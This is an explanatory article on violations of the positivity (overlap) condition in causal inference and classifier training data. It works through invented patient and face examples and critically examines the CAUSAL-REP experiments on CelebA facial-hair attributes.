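# When a spurious attribute appears with only one label: violations of the positivity (overlap) condition in training data

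## What overlap means and why an empty group matters

Positivity, or overlap, is a condition from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of interventions such as treatments and policies. It requires every kind of case to occur in every group under comparison. For a drug study to draw conclusions about both old and young patients, it needs people in each age group who took the drug and people who did not. In machine learning, the condition fails when some combination of label and attribute never occurs in the training data. A classifier can then score almost perfectly on the combinations it has seen while its behaviour on the missing one remains unknown.

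Take 1,000 photographs of faces, invented for illustration, and a classifier that has to tell men from women.

| | Moustache | No moustache |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 470 | 60 |
| Woman | 0 | 470 |

The label is what the classifier has to predict, here "man" or "woman". The moustache is a spurious attribute, or nuisance: it predicts the label in these photographs without determining it, and the link may change, since men shave and some women have facial hair. The core feature is the property that does determine the label and should go on predicting it in other photographs. Suppose for simplicity that this is the shape of the face. Each cell of the table is a group, meaning all examples that share one combination of label and attribute, and "woman, moustache" is an empty group. Someone who sorted the photographs by moustache alone would get 940 of the 1,000 right. (With the roles reversed, so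 that the task is to spot moustaches and sex is the cue, the same cell is empty and the score is again 940.)

### The average effect of a treatment

The algebra of an empty cell is easiest to see in causal inference, which has an exact account of how such a cell affects an estimate. Let $T$ be 1 for a patient who receives a treatment and 0 otherwise, let $X$ be the characteristics recorded before treatment, and let $Y$ be the outcome. Every patient has two potential outcomes, $Y(1)$ with the treatment and $Y(0)$ without it. Only one of them occurs, so nobody can observe the difference for a single patient. A study can instead try to estimate the average treatment effect, $E[Y(1)-Y(0)]$, which is the mean difference over a population.

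The propensity score is the probability of receiving the treatment given the observed characteristics, $P(T=1\mid X=x)$. Positivity says that this probability is never 0 and never 1:

$$0 < P(T=1\mid X=x) < 1 \quad\text{for every } x \text{ that occurs in the population.}$$

In the face table, the moustache corresponds to the treatment and the label to the patient's characteristics. The score is 470/530, or about 0.89, for men and 0 for women, so positivity fails.

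Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, derive the average outcome under treatment level $t$ in three steps, and the place where the condition enters is easy to miss. The average over everyone is first of all a weighted average over strata, a stratum being the set of patients who share the same $x$:

$$E[Y(t)] = \sum_x E[Y(t)\mid X=x]\,P(X=x).$$

The second step assumes exchangeability, also known as no unmeasured confounding: among patients with the same $x$, who gets the treatment has nothing to do with their potential outcomes. The patients in a stratum who received $t$ can then stand in for the whole stratum, and $E[Y(t)\mid X=x]$ becomes $E[Y(t)\mid T=t, X=x]$. The third step, consistency, says that the outcome on record for someone who received $t$ is that person's $Y(t)$. Subtracting the result for $t=0$ from the result for $t=1$ gives the adjustment formula:

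$$E[Y(1)-Y(0)] = \sum_x \big(E[Y\mid T=1,X=x]-E[Y\mid T=0,X=x]\big)\,P(X=x).$$

Every quantity on the right is an ordinary average of recorded data, provided there is something to average. Now let $x'$ be a stratum in which everybody receives the treatment. The second term in the bracket is

$$E[Y\mid T=0,X=x'] = \frac{E[Y\cdot \mathbf{1}\{T=0\}\mid X=x']}{P(T=0\mid X=x')} = \frac{0}{0}.$$

The second step needs untreated patients to represent the stratum, but there are none. Knowing every other stratum perfectly does not help, because the undefined term has positive weight $P(X=x')$ in the sum.

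### Forty per cent of patients, all treated

To illustrate how much this matters, we use an invented example of 1,000 patients, of whom 600 have a moderate form of a disease and 400 have a severe form. Doctors give a drug to half of the moderate cases and all of the severe ones. The outcome is 1 if a patient recovers and 0 otherwise. We assume exchangeability holds within each form of the disease.

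| Patients | Number | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate, treated | 300 | 210 (70%) |
| Moderate, untreated | 300 | 150 (50%) |
| Severe, treated | 400 | 200 (50%) |
| Severe, untreated | 0 | unknown |

If everyone took the drug, the recovery rate would be $0.6\times0.7+0.4\times0.5=0.62$. If nobody took it, the rate would be $0.6\times0.5+0.4\times q$, where $q$ is the share of severe patients who would recover without the drug. The data include no untreated severe patients, so $q$ could be anything from 0 to 1, and the recovery rate without the drug could be anything from 0.30 to 0.70. The average effect therefore lies between $0.62-0.70=-0.08$ and $0.62-0.30=0.32$. The width of that interval, 0.4, equals the share of patients who are severe. Because the interval includes zero, the data can't show whether the drug helps or harms patients on average.

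Data from a million patients at the same hospitals would give very precise estimates of the 70% and the two 50% figures. But the 400,000 severe patients among them would all be on the drug, so the interval would still be 0.4 wide. The average effect here is not identifiable, meaning that the data distribution and the stated assumptions do not determine it, however large the sample.

Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025) prove the general version in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*. For an outcome between 0 and 1, with all confounders recorded, the width of the interval equals the share of the population whose propensity score is 0 or 1. A small stratum without overlap therefore adds little width. If severe cases made up 10% of patients instead of 40% and all the rates stayed the same, the effect would lie between 0.13 and 0.23, which is clearly positive even though a cell is still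 empty.

Older bounds, named after the economist Charles Manski, assume only that the outcome has known limits. For a binary outcome, they are always 1 wide and include zero; in the 40% example, they run from −0.44 to 0.56. So assuming no unmeasured confounding narrows the bounds even where overlap fails, but it cannot reduce them to a single value. Lee and Weidner (2021), in *Bounding Treatment Effects by Pooling Limited Information across Observations*, likewise note that their own intervals are valid without overlap but need not shrink to a point as the sample grows.

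### Impossible, unlucky or merely rare

A structural violation occurs when some people could not have received one of the treatments. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, gives the example of clot-dissolving drugs, which guidelines rule out for patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke. Another example, from Zivich and colleagues, is the effect of pregnancy on heart disease "for all persons living in the United States", many of whom cannot become pregnant. According to *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses* (2026), structural violations come from a badly defined target population, perhaps one that lacks an exclusion criterion, and no statistical procedure can repair them.

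In a chance violation, members of a group could have received the treatment, but none of those in the sample did. *On Adaptive Propensity Score Truncation in Causal Inference* (2017) cites the case of a small study of daily aspirin and heart attacks in which, by chance, no one aged 31 to 35 took aspirin. More data usually fixes this, at least when the characteristics fall into a few categories. Zivich and colleagues point out that with a continuous variable, such as exact age or body mass index, some values will lack a treated or an untreated person in any finite sample.

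A group that is empty by chance can look the same in the data as one that must be empty. Zivich and colleagues show a table in which one stratum has 15 treated people and no untreated ones, and describe two populations that could have produced it. In the first, people of this kind cannot go untreated. In the second, they go untreated with probability 0.01, so a sample of 15 would include no untreated people about 86% of the time. Telling these populations apart requires knowledge from outside the table. The distinction matters because a larger sample helps only in the second.

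A near-violation is milder because the group exists, but it is so small that estimates based on it are unstable. Inverse probability weighting, a common estimator, counts each treated person $1/P(T=1\mid X=x)$ times and each untreated person $1/P(T=0\mid X=x)$ times, so that the treated and untreated samples each resemble the full population. An untreated patient in a stratum where 99% receive the drug counts as 100 people, so the estimate shifts sharply depending on whether that one patient recovers. The average effect is still identifiable, and a large enough sample would give a precise estimate, but the available sample may be far too small.

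Analysts usually look for all three by estimating propensity scores and comparing their distribution in the treated and untreated. Wolf, Shabat and Shteingart (2021), in *Positivity Validation Detection and Explainability via Zero Fraction Multi-Hypothesis Testing*, automated this check with a program that sorts the scores into 100 bins, flags bins with people from only one group, tests whether chance could explain the absence, and describes the flagged region with a decision tree. They tried it on data from a software company's marketing emails, after deleting from the recipients every customer whose profile was 1,500 to 1,800 days old and whose last email was less than 50 days earlier. The program recovered the deleted region. Yet 54 of the 79 studies reviewed in *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* neither mentioned positivity nor reported a check for it.

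### Four responses and what each gives up

Trimming drops the people without counterparts. A common rule discards everyone with a propensity score below 0.1 or above 0.9. In the example, this removes all 400 severe patients and leaves an effect of $0.7-0.5=0.20$. That is a sound estimate for moderate cases, but it does not apply to the severe patients, who may be the ones a doctor worries about most.

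Overlap weights do something similar without a cutoff. Each stratum gets a weight proportional to the propensity score times one minus the score, which is 0.25 at a score of 0.5, about 0.05 at 0.95, and 0 at 1. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*, list the advantages of these weights, including the smallest large-sample variance in this family of weightings. In the example, the estimate is again 0.20 and again applies only to moderate cases. Both methods change the quantity being estimated whenever the effect differs between patients. Liu and colleagues distinguish them from truncation, which keeps every patient and caps the extreme weights but introduces some bias. Truncation does not help with a stratum that has no untreated patients, because there is no weight to cap.

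An analyst who still wants the effect for the full population can use a model to fill the empty cell. If the drug adds the same 20 percentage points to everybody's chances, $q$ is 0.30 and the average effect is 0.20. If it multiplies everybody's chances by 1.4, $q$ is about 0.36 and the average effect is about 0.18. If it does nothing for severe cases, $q$ is 0.50 and the average effect is 0.12. All three models fit all 1,000 records equally well. *How do causal assumptions work* (2026), a guide for beginners, calls it "lucky" when an effect from one kind of hospital turns out to hold in another kind with no data.

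Extrapolation is easier to defend when the gap is narrow. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors* (2021) defends it for people who could have received either treatment and who resemble others with both outcomes on record, and reserves trimming and weighting for structural violations. That division seems right, although *Incremental causal effects* (2021) warns that even in near-violations, a regression that looks stable may only have replaced high variance with high bias. Flexible machine learning does not avoid the choice. When Zivich and colleagues considered a random forest for the propensity scores in their 15-person stratum, the result depended on the minimum leaf size. With at least ten people per leaf, the estimates were close to those of a simple logistic model. With a minimum of five, the forest could return a probability of exactly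 zero, which made the estimator divide by zero.

Bounds keep the original question and the full population, but they give a range instead of a single number. They also require an outcome with known limits. For all 1,000 patients in the example, the range is −0.08 to 0.32, and whether that is useful depends on the decision at hand.

### The same condition for a classifier

Most classifiers come from empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is ordinary training: choose the model with the lowest average error on the training data. Write $p_g$ for the share of group $g$ in the training data and $\text{err}_g$ for the model's error rate on that group. ERM then minimizes

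$$\sum_g p_g\,\text{err}_g.$$

A small group has little weight in this sum, and an empty one has none.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reported worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, alongside average accuracy. Its Waterbirds dataset consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, with waterbirds mostly on water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Networks trained by ERM reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where the task was to predict hair colour and the nuisance was sex, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

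These are near-violations, and the rare examples are very useful. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) checks which predictions flip under a small disturbance to find the training images that break the Waterbirds correlation, then uses those images to rebalance the training set. This raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, not far from the 85.8% reached with true group labels. Rebalancing, like any correction by weights, needs at least one example to act on, so it can't help with women with moustaches, a group that has no examples in the face table.

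For training data, the condition therefore means that if a test set can contain a group, we must know something about inputs from that group, either from examples or from an assumption. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, call the version that relies on examples "sufficient support". The support of a distribution is the set of values it can produce, and sufficient support requires every input the test distribution can produce to have at least some minimum density $\epsilon>0$ in training. Much research on spurious correlations assumes this at the level of groups. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) is one of the exceptions, and describes earlier work as often assuming the same groups in training and test.

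### One empty group and complete correlation

*Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) uses one name, perfect spurious correlation, for the extreme case in which groups are absent from training. It matters a good deal how many are absent. Consider three rules for the faces. The face rule goes by the shape of the face. The moustache rule answers "man" if there is a moustache. The either-cue rule answers "man" if the face has a male shape or there is a moustache. With one empty group, the rules do as follows:

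| Group | Training faces | Face rule | Moustache rule | Either-cue rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, moustache | 470 | right | right | right |
| Man, no moustache | 60 | right | wrong | right |
| Woman, no moustache | 470 | right | right | right |
| Woman, moustache | 0 | right | wrong | wrong |

Now delete the 60 clean-shaven men. The attribute predicts the label perfectly in what remains, two of the four groups are empty, and the correlation is complete:

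| Group | Training faces | Face rule | Moustache rule | Either-cue rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, moustache | 470 | right | right | right |
| Man, no moustache | 0 | right | wrong | right |
| Woman, no moustache | 470 | right | right | right |
| Woman, moustache | 0 | right | wrong | wrong |

In the first table, the moustache rule makes 60 errors on the clean-shaven men. The either-cue rule makes no training errors, but it would misclassify every woman with a moustache. So even when only one group is empty, a model can fit the training data perfectly and still fail completely on that group.

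An assumption can remove that room. Suppose the score for "man" is a baseline, plus an amount for a male face, plus an amount for a moustache, with 1 meaning "man" and 0 meaning "woman". Women without moustaches score 0, so the baseline is 0. Clean-shaven men score 1, so a male face adds 1. Men with moustaches also score 1, so a moustache adds nothing, and a woman with a moustache must score 0. The same reasoning set $q$ to 0.30 for the severe patients by adding 20 percentage points to everyone's chances. It has the same weakness here, because the sum has three unknowns and fits the three filled groups exactly, so only examples from the fourth group could show it to be false.

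Under complete correlation, the same assumption is not enough to determine how much the face and the moustache each contribute. The baseline is still 0 and the two amounts must add up to 1, but any split between them fits the data. There are two equations for three unknowns, and more photographs of the same two kinds would only repeat those equations. The same problem arises in a hospital that treats every severe patient and no moderate one. Liu and colleagues note that with no overlap anywhere, none of the weighted effects is identifiable either, because there is no subpopulation to which the estimate could be restricted.

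Johansson and colleagues give an example in which points lie in a square and the label is 1 if the vertical coordinate is positive. All training points come from the upper-left and lower-right quarters, so in training the label is also 1 exactly when the horizontal coordinate is negative. All test points come from the other two quarters. A model that uses the vertical coordinate is right on every point, while one that uses the horizontal coordinate is right on every training point but wrong on every test point. Some popular methods use unlabelled test points to look for a representation (the shorter list of numbers into which a model turns an input before predicting) that has the same distribution in training and test. These methods can't distinguish the two models here, because each coordinate on its own has the same distribution in both sets. Both models therefore score perfectly, and choosing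 between them requires something beyond the labelled data.

### Why held-out data does not reveal the problem

Developers normally check a classifier on held-out data, which are examples from the same source that were not used in training. Another 1,000 faces from the original source would contain roughly 470 men with moustaches, 60 men without, 470 women without, and no women with moustaches. The face rule and the either-cue rule would both score 100%. The empty group's weight $p_g$ is zero in the held-out average, as it was in the training average, so the error on that group can be anything from 0 to 1 without changing the result. If a classifier scores 100% on the held-out data and is then tested on all four groups in equal numbers, its accuracy may be anywhere from 75% to 100% if one group was empty in the original data, and from 50% to 100% if two were. The width of the range is the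 share of test cases from the empty groups, as it was for the patients.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a training process as underspecified when it could return many models with equally good held-out performance, and traces the ambiguity to "a lack of positivity". The paper distinguishes this from a more familiar failure, in which a model has to use a spurious attribute to reach the best possible held-out accuracy. For example, doctors sometimes draw in surgical ink around skin lesions they believe to be cancerous, and a model may need the ink because it can reflect information that the photograph of the lesion lacks. In an underspecified problem, the right model does as well on held-out data as the wrong ones, so the developer can't use held-out performance to pick it. D'Amour and colleagues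 trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. The models matched on held-out data but differed on stress tests, which are evaluations designed to probe one particular kind of behaviour.

Reporting worst-group accuracy instead of average accuracy does not solve this problem. On held-out data from the training distribution, the worst group can only be one of the three that occur, and the face rule and the either-cue rule both score 100% on each of them.

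## Moustaches and goatees in CelebA: the CAUSAL-REP experiment

Positivity can fail in photographs of real people too. Wang and Jordan (2024), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, tested CAUSAL-REP on samples from CelebA, the celebrity photographs that Sagawa and colleagues also used. In these samples, every moustache and goatee is on a man. CAUSAL-REP is meant to learn representations that capture core features and leave out spurious ones. The method assumes positivity, so these samples show how it performs when that assumption fails.

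In both experiments, facial hair is the target (the label to predict) and "male" is the spurious attribute. These roles are reversed in the 1,000-face table, although the same cell is empty. The paper says that the spurious features violate positivity and then, after a colon, that moustaches and goatees appear only on males, so a reader could mistake the moustache for the spurious feature.

### Sufficient and necessary causes of a label

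Adding a dog's face to a picture without a dog would make annotators label it "dog", so the face is a sufficient cause of the label. Adding grass would not, however often dogs and grass occur together. Removing the face from a picture of a dog would remove the label, so the face is also a necessary cause. The combined feature "dog's face plus four legs" is not a necessary cause, because hiding one leg would remove the feature without changing the label.

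Wang and Jordan turn this into probabilities that they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Let $Z$ be 1 if an image has the feature and $Y$ be 1 if it has the label. $Y(Z=1)$ is the label that annotators would give if the feature were present, and $Y(Z=0)$ the label they would give if it were absent. Non-spuriousness is the probability of sufficiency (PS), efficiency is the probability of necessity (PN), and PNS is the probability of both together:

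$$\text{PS}=P\big(Y(Z{=}1)=1\mid Z=0,Y=0\big)$$

$$\text{PN}=P\big(Y(Z{=}0)=0\mid Z=1,Y=1\big)$$

$$\text{PNS}=P\big(Y(Z{=}1)=1,\;Y(Z{=}0)=0\big)$$

PS is a probability among images that lack both the feature and the label, and it can be undefined if there are no such images. If the feature is "male" and the label is "no moustache", these would be images of women with moustaches, and there are none. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) encounters the same problem in an example about loans, where the PS of an applicant's gender is undefined because women with bad credit and a loan have probability zero in the model.

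Nobody can count PNS directly, since no photograph exists both with and without the feature. Interventions give a lower bound. Writing $do(Z=1)$ for changing images so that the feature is present,

$$\text{PNS}\;\ge\;P(Y=1\mid do(Z=1))-P(Y=1\mid do(Z=0)).$$

The first term covers images that have the label only when the feature is present and images that have it either way. The second covers images that have the label either way and images that have it only when the feature is absent. Subtracting the second term from the first leaves PNS minus the share of images that have the label only when the feature is absent. The bound is therefore exact if there are no such images, a condition called monotonicity.

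One of the paper's simulations shows how loose the bound can be. A feature is present in 40% of cases, and the label matches it except for a random 20% of labels that are flipped. The label is then 1 in 80% of cases with the feature and in 20% of cases without it, which gives a bound of 0.6. The true PNS is 0.8, because the label follows the feature unless it is flipped. But another mechanism, in which 60% of labels follow the feature, 20% are always 1 and 20% are always 0, would produce the same data with a PNS of 0.6, so even unlimited data of this kind could not distinguish the two mechanisms.

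The simulation also has a second feature, a noisy copy of the first with no effect on this label. The copy's bound misleadingly rises as the copy becomes more accurate. CAUSAL-REP therefore uses a conditional version that compares the label with and without a feature while holding the other features fixed. For the noisy copy, this comparison correctly gives $0.8-0.8=0$. The comparison fails if the two features always agree, because no case then has one on and the other off, which leaves half of the comparison without data.

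### The three conditions of Proposition 1

The bound is about interventions, and a dataset of photographs contains none. The usual obstacle, confounding, is absent by assumption, because annotators see only the image and so only the image affects the label. The obstacle here is that pixels depend heavily on one another, so most combinations of pixel values never occur and the data don't determine what label those combinations would get. If one pixel $x_j$ always equals some function $g$ of the others, adding any multiple of $x_j-g$ to a predictor leaves its output on every real image unchanged. This is also a failure of overlap, but among pixel values instead of groups. Wang and Jordan link it to the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described.

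Their model attributes the dependence to an unobserved common cause $C$, such as the overall design of the image, and treats the pixels as independent of one another once $C$ is fixed. Proposition 1 considers a representation $f(X)$ that uses only a subset $S$ of the pixels, and gives three conditions under which its effect on the label is identifiable:

- Pinpointability: the image determines $C$, so that $C=h(X)$ for some function $h$.
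- Positivity: any range of values that the pixels in $S$ can take overall, they can also take at each value of $C$.
- Observability: the pixels in $S$ can jointly take every combination of values, so none of them is a function of the rest.

The effect is then

$$P(Y\mid do(f(X)=z))=\int P(Y\mid f(X)=z,\,C=c)\,P(c)\,dc.$$

This is the adjustment formula again, with $C$ in place of a patient's characteristics.

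The first two conditions are hard to satisfy together. If $S$ contains every pixel, the image determines $C$, so no other value of $C$ can occur with it and positivity fails. Wang and Jordan expect positivity to be more plausible for a representation that uses a few pixels far apart. A moustache is a patch of neighbouring pixels, which is closer to the case where positivity fails.

### CAUSAL-REP step by step

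1. Fit a model of the images, without their labels, to estimate $C$. For CelebA this was a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, here 64, and reconstructs the image from them. The values inferred for an image serve as its $C$. Pinpointability holds approximately if the model leaves little uncertainty about them. In a small worked example, Wang and Jordan accept variances below 0.01 and call the threshold subjective.
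2. Choose a family of representations. For CelebA this was a two-layer network that outputs 20 numbers per image.
3. Fit a model that predicts the label from those outputs and $C$ together.
4. Change the representation to increase the sum of the logarithms of the conditional PNS bounds, one for each output. With a linear model in step 3, an output scores well if it varies between images and if the predicted label moves with it while the other outputs and $C$ stay fixed. Steps 3 and 4 repeat.
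5. Throw $C$ away and train an ordinary classifier on the finished representation. The method places no constraint on how $C$ relates to the label, so a classifier that used $C$ could bring the spurious attribute back in.

During step 4, the objective also includes a penalty term:

$$\lambda\left[\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}\log(1-R_j^2)-\alpha\lVert W\rVert^2\right].$$

Here $d$ is the number of outputs, and $R_j^2$ is the share of the variation in output $j$ that $C$ explains. The logarithm is 0 when $C$ explains nothing, −2.3 at 90%, −4.6 at 99%, and minus infinity when $C$ explains everything. It therefore pushes the search away from outputs that barely vary once $C$ is fixed, where positivity is close to failing. The second part keeps the network's weights $W$ small, so that the representation relies on fewer pixels and observability is more plausible.

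$R^2$, and therefore the penalty, hardly differs between an empty group and a small one. Suppose $C$ recorded only a person's sex, and take the moustache as the feature in the 1,000-face table. Positivity fails outright for women, $R^2$ is 0.79 and the logarithm is −1.54. Now suppose the table had 30 women with moustaches, 30 men without, and 470 people in each of the other two cells. Positivity would hold, but $R^2$ would still be 0.77 and the logarithm −1.49.

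Sex affects many parts of a face at once, so $C$ probably contains it. In that case, the formula in Proposition 1 requires the label probability for women with moustaches, which is 0/0, as in the treatment example. Proposition 1 would then give no guarantee for the facial-hair experiments.

### Seven pairs of attributes

For each pair of attributes, Wang and Jordan drew 5,000 training images in which the target and the spurious attribute were strongly correlated, and 5,000 test images in which they were weakly or negatively correlated. They compared CAUSAL-REP with a network trained directly on the labels, using its last hidden layer as the representation, and with a classifier trained on the VAE's numbers. The three middle columns give test accuracy, with the spread in brackets, presumably a standard deviation over repeated runs.

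| Target | Spurious attribute | Direct network | VAE | CAUSAL-REP | Training correlation | Test correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arched eyebrows | Bags under eyes | 0.514 (0.029) | 0.499 (0.012) | 0.539 (0.036) | 0.784 | −0.797 |
| Arched eyebrows | Earrings | 0.504 (0.022) | 0.494 (0.008) | 0.521 (0.025) | 0.799 | −0.791 |
| Attractive | Necklace | 0.505 (0.030) | 0.485 (0.018) | 0.537 (0.022) | 0.793 | −0.787 |
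| Black hair | Mouth open | 0.566 (0.060) | 0.505 (0.010) | 0.594 (0.033) | 0.791 | −0.795 |
| Goatee | Male | 0.566 (0.102) | 0.867 (0.165) | 0.728 (0.073) | 0.889 | 0.053 |
| Moustache | Black hair | 0.512 (0.037) | 0.540 (0.005) | 0.525 (0.023) | 0.764 | −0.778 |
| Moustache | Male | 0.555 (0.097) | 0.855 (0.212) | 0.787 (0.066) | 0.892 | 0.088 |

CAUSAL-REP beats the direct network in every row. In the five rows with a negative test correlation, the margin is only 0.013 to 0.032, roughly the size of the spreads. No method reaches 0.6 in those rows, and random guessing would score 0.5 if the test labels were balanced. The margins are much larger in the two facial-hair rows, 0.162 for goatees and 0.232 for moustaches, but the VAE beats CAUSAL-REP in both. Wang and Jordan describe the VAE's wins as an exception that arises when the training correlation approaches 0.9, but the VAE also comes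 first for moustaches and black hair, where the correlation is 0.764.

The method has stronger support from experiments in which all the groups exist. One used images of the digits 3 and 8 in red or green, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, so the best possible accuracy was 0.75. The test reversed the link between digit and colour. CAUSAL-REP stayed close to 0.75 for training correlations up to 0.9, while the direct network got steadily worse. In text, the benefit came with a considerable loss of accuracy on ordinary data. On one set of Kindle reviews, CAUSAL-REP scored 0.572 against 0.468 for logistic regression on a test designed to expose reliance on spurious words, but 0.618 against 0.850 on ordinary held-out reviews.

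### Why the test correlation stops at zero

The facial-hair rows look like the method's best results, but their test is of a different kind. For two yes-or-no attributes, the correlation has the same sign as

$$P(\text{man, moustache})\,P(\text{woman, none})-P(\text{woman, moustache})\,P(\text{man, none}).$$

Because none of the photographs show a woman with a moustache, the second product is zero and no choice of sample can make the correlation negative. In the other five rows, the test could reverse the training pattern because two groups of images contradicted it. Here only clean-shaven men contradict it, and adding more of them moves the correlation towards zero but never past it, which explains the 0.088 and 0.053.

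Scores from different rows are therefore not comparable. CAUSAL-REP's accuracy on moustaches is 0.787 when the spurious attribute is "male" and 0.525 when it is "black hair". The "black hair" test contains many images that contradict the training pattern in both directions, so the higher score for "male" does not show that an empty group is harmless.

In training, the moustache row has one empty group and a correlation of 0.892, which is short of complete. The 1,000-face table has almost the same correlation, 0.887. In that table's proportions, 5,000 training images would include 2,350 men with moustaches, 300 men without, 2,350 women without, and no women with moustaches. The 300 men without moustaches are enough to show that sex alone does not determine the label. But a model could still learn a counterpart of the either-cue rule, predicting "moustache" only when a face is male and has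 a moustache. The test cannot expose that rule, because the test images include no women with moustaches either. A high score in these two rows can therefore show that a model stopped relying on sex alone, but it provides no evidence about how the model treats women with moustaches.

### Could a constant answer explain the VAE's scores?

A classifier that always predicts "no moustache" has learned nothing but still scores well if moustaches are rare in the test set. The paper does not report the group sizes, so readers cannot tell from it whether they were rare. Its appendix describes how the coloured digits were made and refers to the published code, but gives no counts for CelebA.

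The correlation does narrow the possibilities. Let $m$ be the share of test images showing men with moustaches and $w$ the share showing women. With the fourth group empty, the correlation $r$ satisfies

$$r^2=\frac{m}{1-m}\cdot\frac{w}{1-w}.$$

For $r=0.088$ the product is about 0.0077, so moustaches, women or both must be scarce. Here are three invented test sets of 5,000 images that all have this correlation:

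| Men with moustaches | Men without | Women without | Score of "no moustache" every time | Score of judging by sex alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 2,462 | 2,500 | 99.2% | 50.8% |
| 725 | 4,057 | 218 | 85.5% | 18.9% |
| 2,500 | 2,462 | 38 | 50.0% | 50.8% |

In the first test set, every method in the paper did worse than a constant answer. In the second, a constant answer scores the same as the VAE. The VAE's 0.855 would be an achievement only in the third. A constant answer could explain the VAE's result, but the published numbers are not enough to tell whether it does. The same doubt applies to CAUSAL-REP's 0.787 and 0.728.

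The VAE's spreads are another reason for suspicion. They are 0.212 and 0.165 in the facial-hair rows and at most 0.018 everywhere else. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so an average of 0.855 with a spread of 0.212 means that some runs went very well and others badly. In the first test set above, if 72% of runs produced a classifier that always answers "no moustache" and 28% produced one that predicts from sex, the average would be 0.86 and the spread 0.22, close to the reported figures. The match may be accidental, because the same construction for goatees gives a spread of 0.22 against the reported 0.165. Averaging the accuracy on images with moustaches and the accuracy on images without them would show whether constant answers explain the VAE's results, since any constant answer scores 50% on that measure.

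In the 2022 preprint of *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, the same table reports "OOD prediction". The journal version uses the term "non-spuriousness test sets" instead and states that a high PNS does not necessarily improve accuracy after a distribution shift. PNS depends on which images are in the population. If most images without a visible dog's face show a dog looking away, annotators will still label them "dog", so the face is no longer necessary for the label. The new name seems more accurate, because the test leaves out the combination missing from training.

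Yang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes*, built on PNS specifically for out-of-distribution prediction, and in their theory the gap is explicit. They define a "PNS risk", which is high when a representation carries little necessary and sufficient information about the label. Their upper limit on this risk in the test data has two parts. One depends on performance in training and on how far the two distributions differ. The other is

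$$P_{\text{test}}(\text{outside the training support})\times(\text{worst possible risk there}).$$

The second part is zero if the training and test data have the same support. If women with moustaches made up a quarter of the test data, the second part would be a quarter of the worst possible risk, and better training results would not reduce it.

### What happens when two features always agree

Removing the clean-shaven men makes the spurious and core features perfectly correlated. Wang and Jordan argue that CAUSAL-REP would then capture neither feature. Their argument assumes that the two features depend on separate sets of pixels. The common cause $C$ has to make the pixels independent of one another, so the two features must also be independent given $C$. But the features are always equal, so they can be independent given $C$ only if neither varies once $C$ is fixed. $C$ must therefore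 determine both features completely. This means that positivity given $C$ fails for each feature and the PNS bounds are not identifiable, so CAUSAL-REP excludes both features, because it considers only representations with identifiable bounds.

This is reasonable, much like trimming in a drug study, but it does more harm here because the dropped features include the core one. A classifier built on the remaining features may do badly even on images like those it was trained on.

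The argument also assumes that the algorithm has the exact $C$, which a fitted VAE only approximates. If the estimated $C$ explained 90% of a feature instead of all of it, the penalty would be −2.3 instead of minus infinity, and a large enough gain in the PNS term could outweigh it. The CelebA and coloured-digit experiments use training correlations of at most about 0.9, so they don't show what the algorithm does at 1.

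A milder form of the same loss can occur without complete correlation. Wang and Jordan acknowledge that if a core feature also drives correlations among many pixels, as a background or texture can, it will end up in $C$ and the method will miss it. They also found that results can be sensitive to how they estimated $C$, mostly when the useful features were closely related to it. For the coloured digits, changing the VAE's size from 16 to 256 latent dimensions made little difference.

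### Independent support

The second half of the paper applies positivity to representations learned without labels. A common goal of this kind of learning is disentanglement, in which each number in the representation stands for a separate feature of the image. Many older methods looked for features that are statistically independent. Wang and Jordan use a weaker, causal definition, in which the features must not affect one another but may be correlated through a common cause.

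Whether one feature affects another is hard to establish from photographs alone. Theorem 7 derives a consequence that one can check. If the common cause $C$ never rules out any value of any feature, then disentangled features have independent support, meaning that the values one feature can take do not depend on the values of the others. The reason is visible in the probability of seeing two values together:

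$$P(z_1,z_2)=\int P(z_1\mid c)\,P(z_2\mid c)\,P(c)\,dc.$$

Positivity requires both conditional probabilities to be greater than zero at every $c$, so every combination must occur, though some may be rare. If two features each range over an interval, their scatter plot fills a rectangle, even if most of the points lie near the diagonal.

The independence-of-support score (IOSS) measures how far a representation's features are from having independent supports. After rescaling every feature to run from 0 to 1, it looks at each combination of values that would be possible if the supports were independent and measures the distance to the nearest combination that occurs. The score is the largest of these distances. A disentangled representation scores 0 if positivity holds.

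Suppose a dataset contains the digits 3 and 8 in red and green, with the colour added afterwards so that neither feature affects the other. The four combinations are the corners of a square, and the score is 0. If every green 3 is removed, one corner is empty, its nearest occupied neighbour is at distance 1, and the score rises to 1. Shape and colour now look entangled, although neither has changed. Removing the red 8s as well makes the correlation complete, but the score stays at 1, so it doesn't distinguish one empty group from complete correlation. However, a single green 3 among a million images would be enough to fill its corner. Wang and Jordan suggest replacing the maximum and minimum with quantiles to make the score more robust in practice.

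The interpretation is even harder for moustaches, because sex does influence facial hair. An empty "woman, moustache" cell may partly reflect that causal link, or it may only reflect which photographs someone collected, and the score would be the same either way. Wang and Jordan give a comparable example from genetics, in which detailed genetic information in $C$ may rule out some skin colours altogether, so that Theorem 7 no longer applies.

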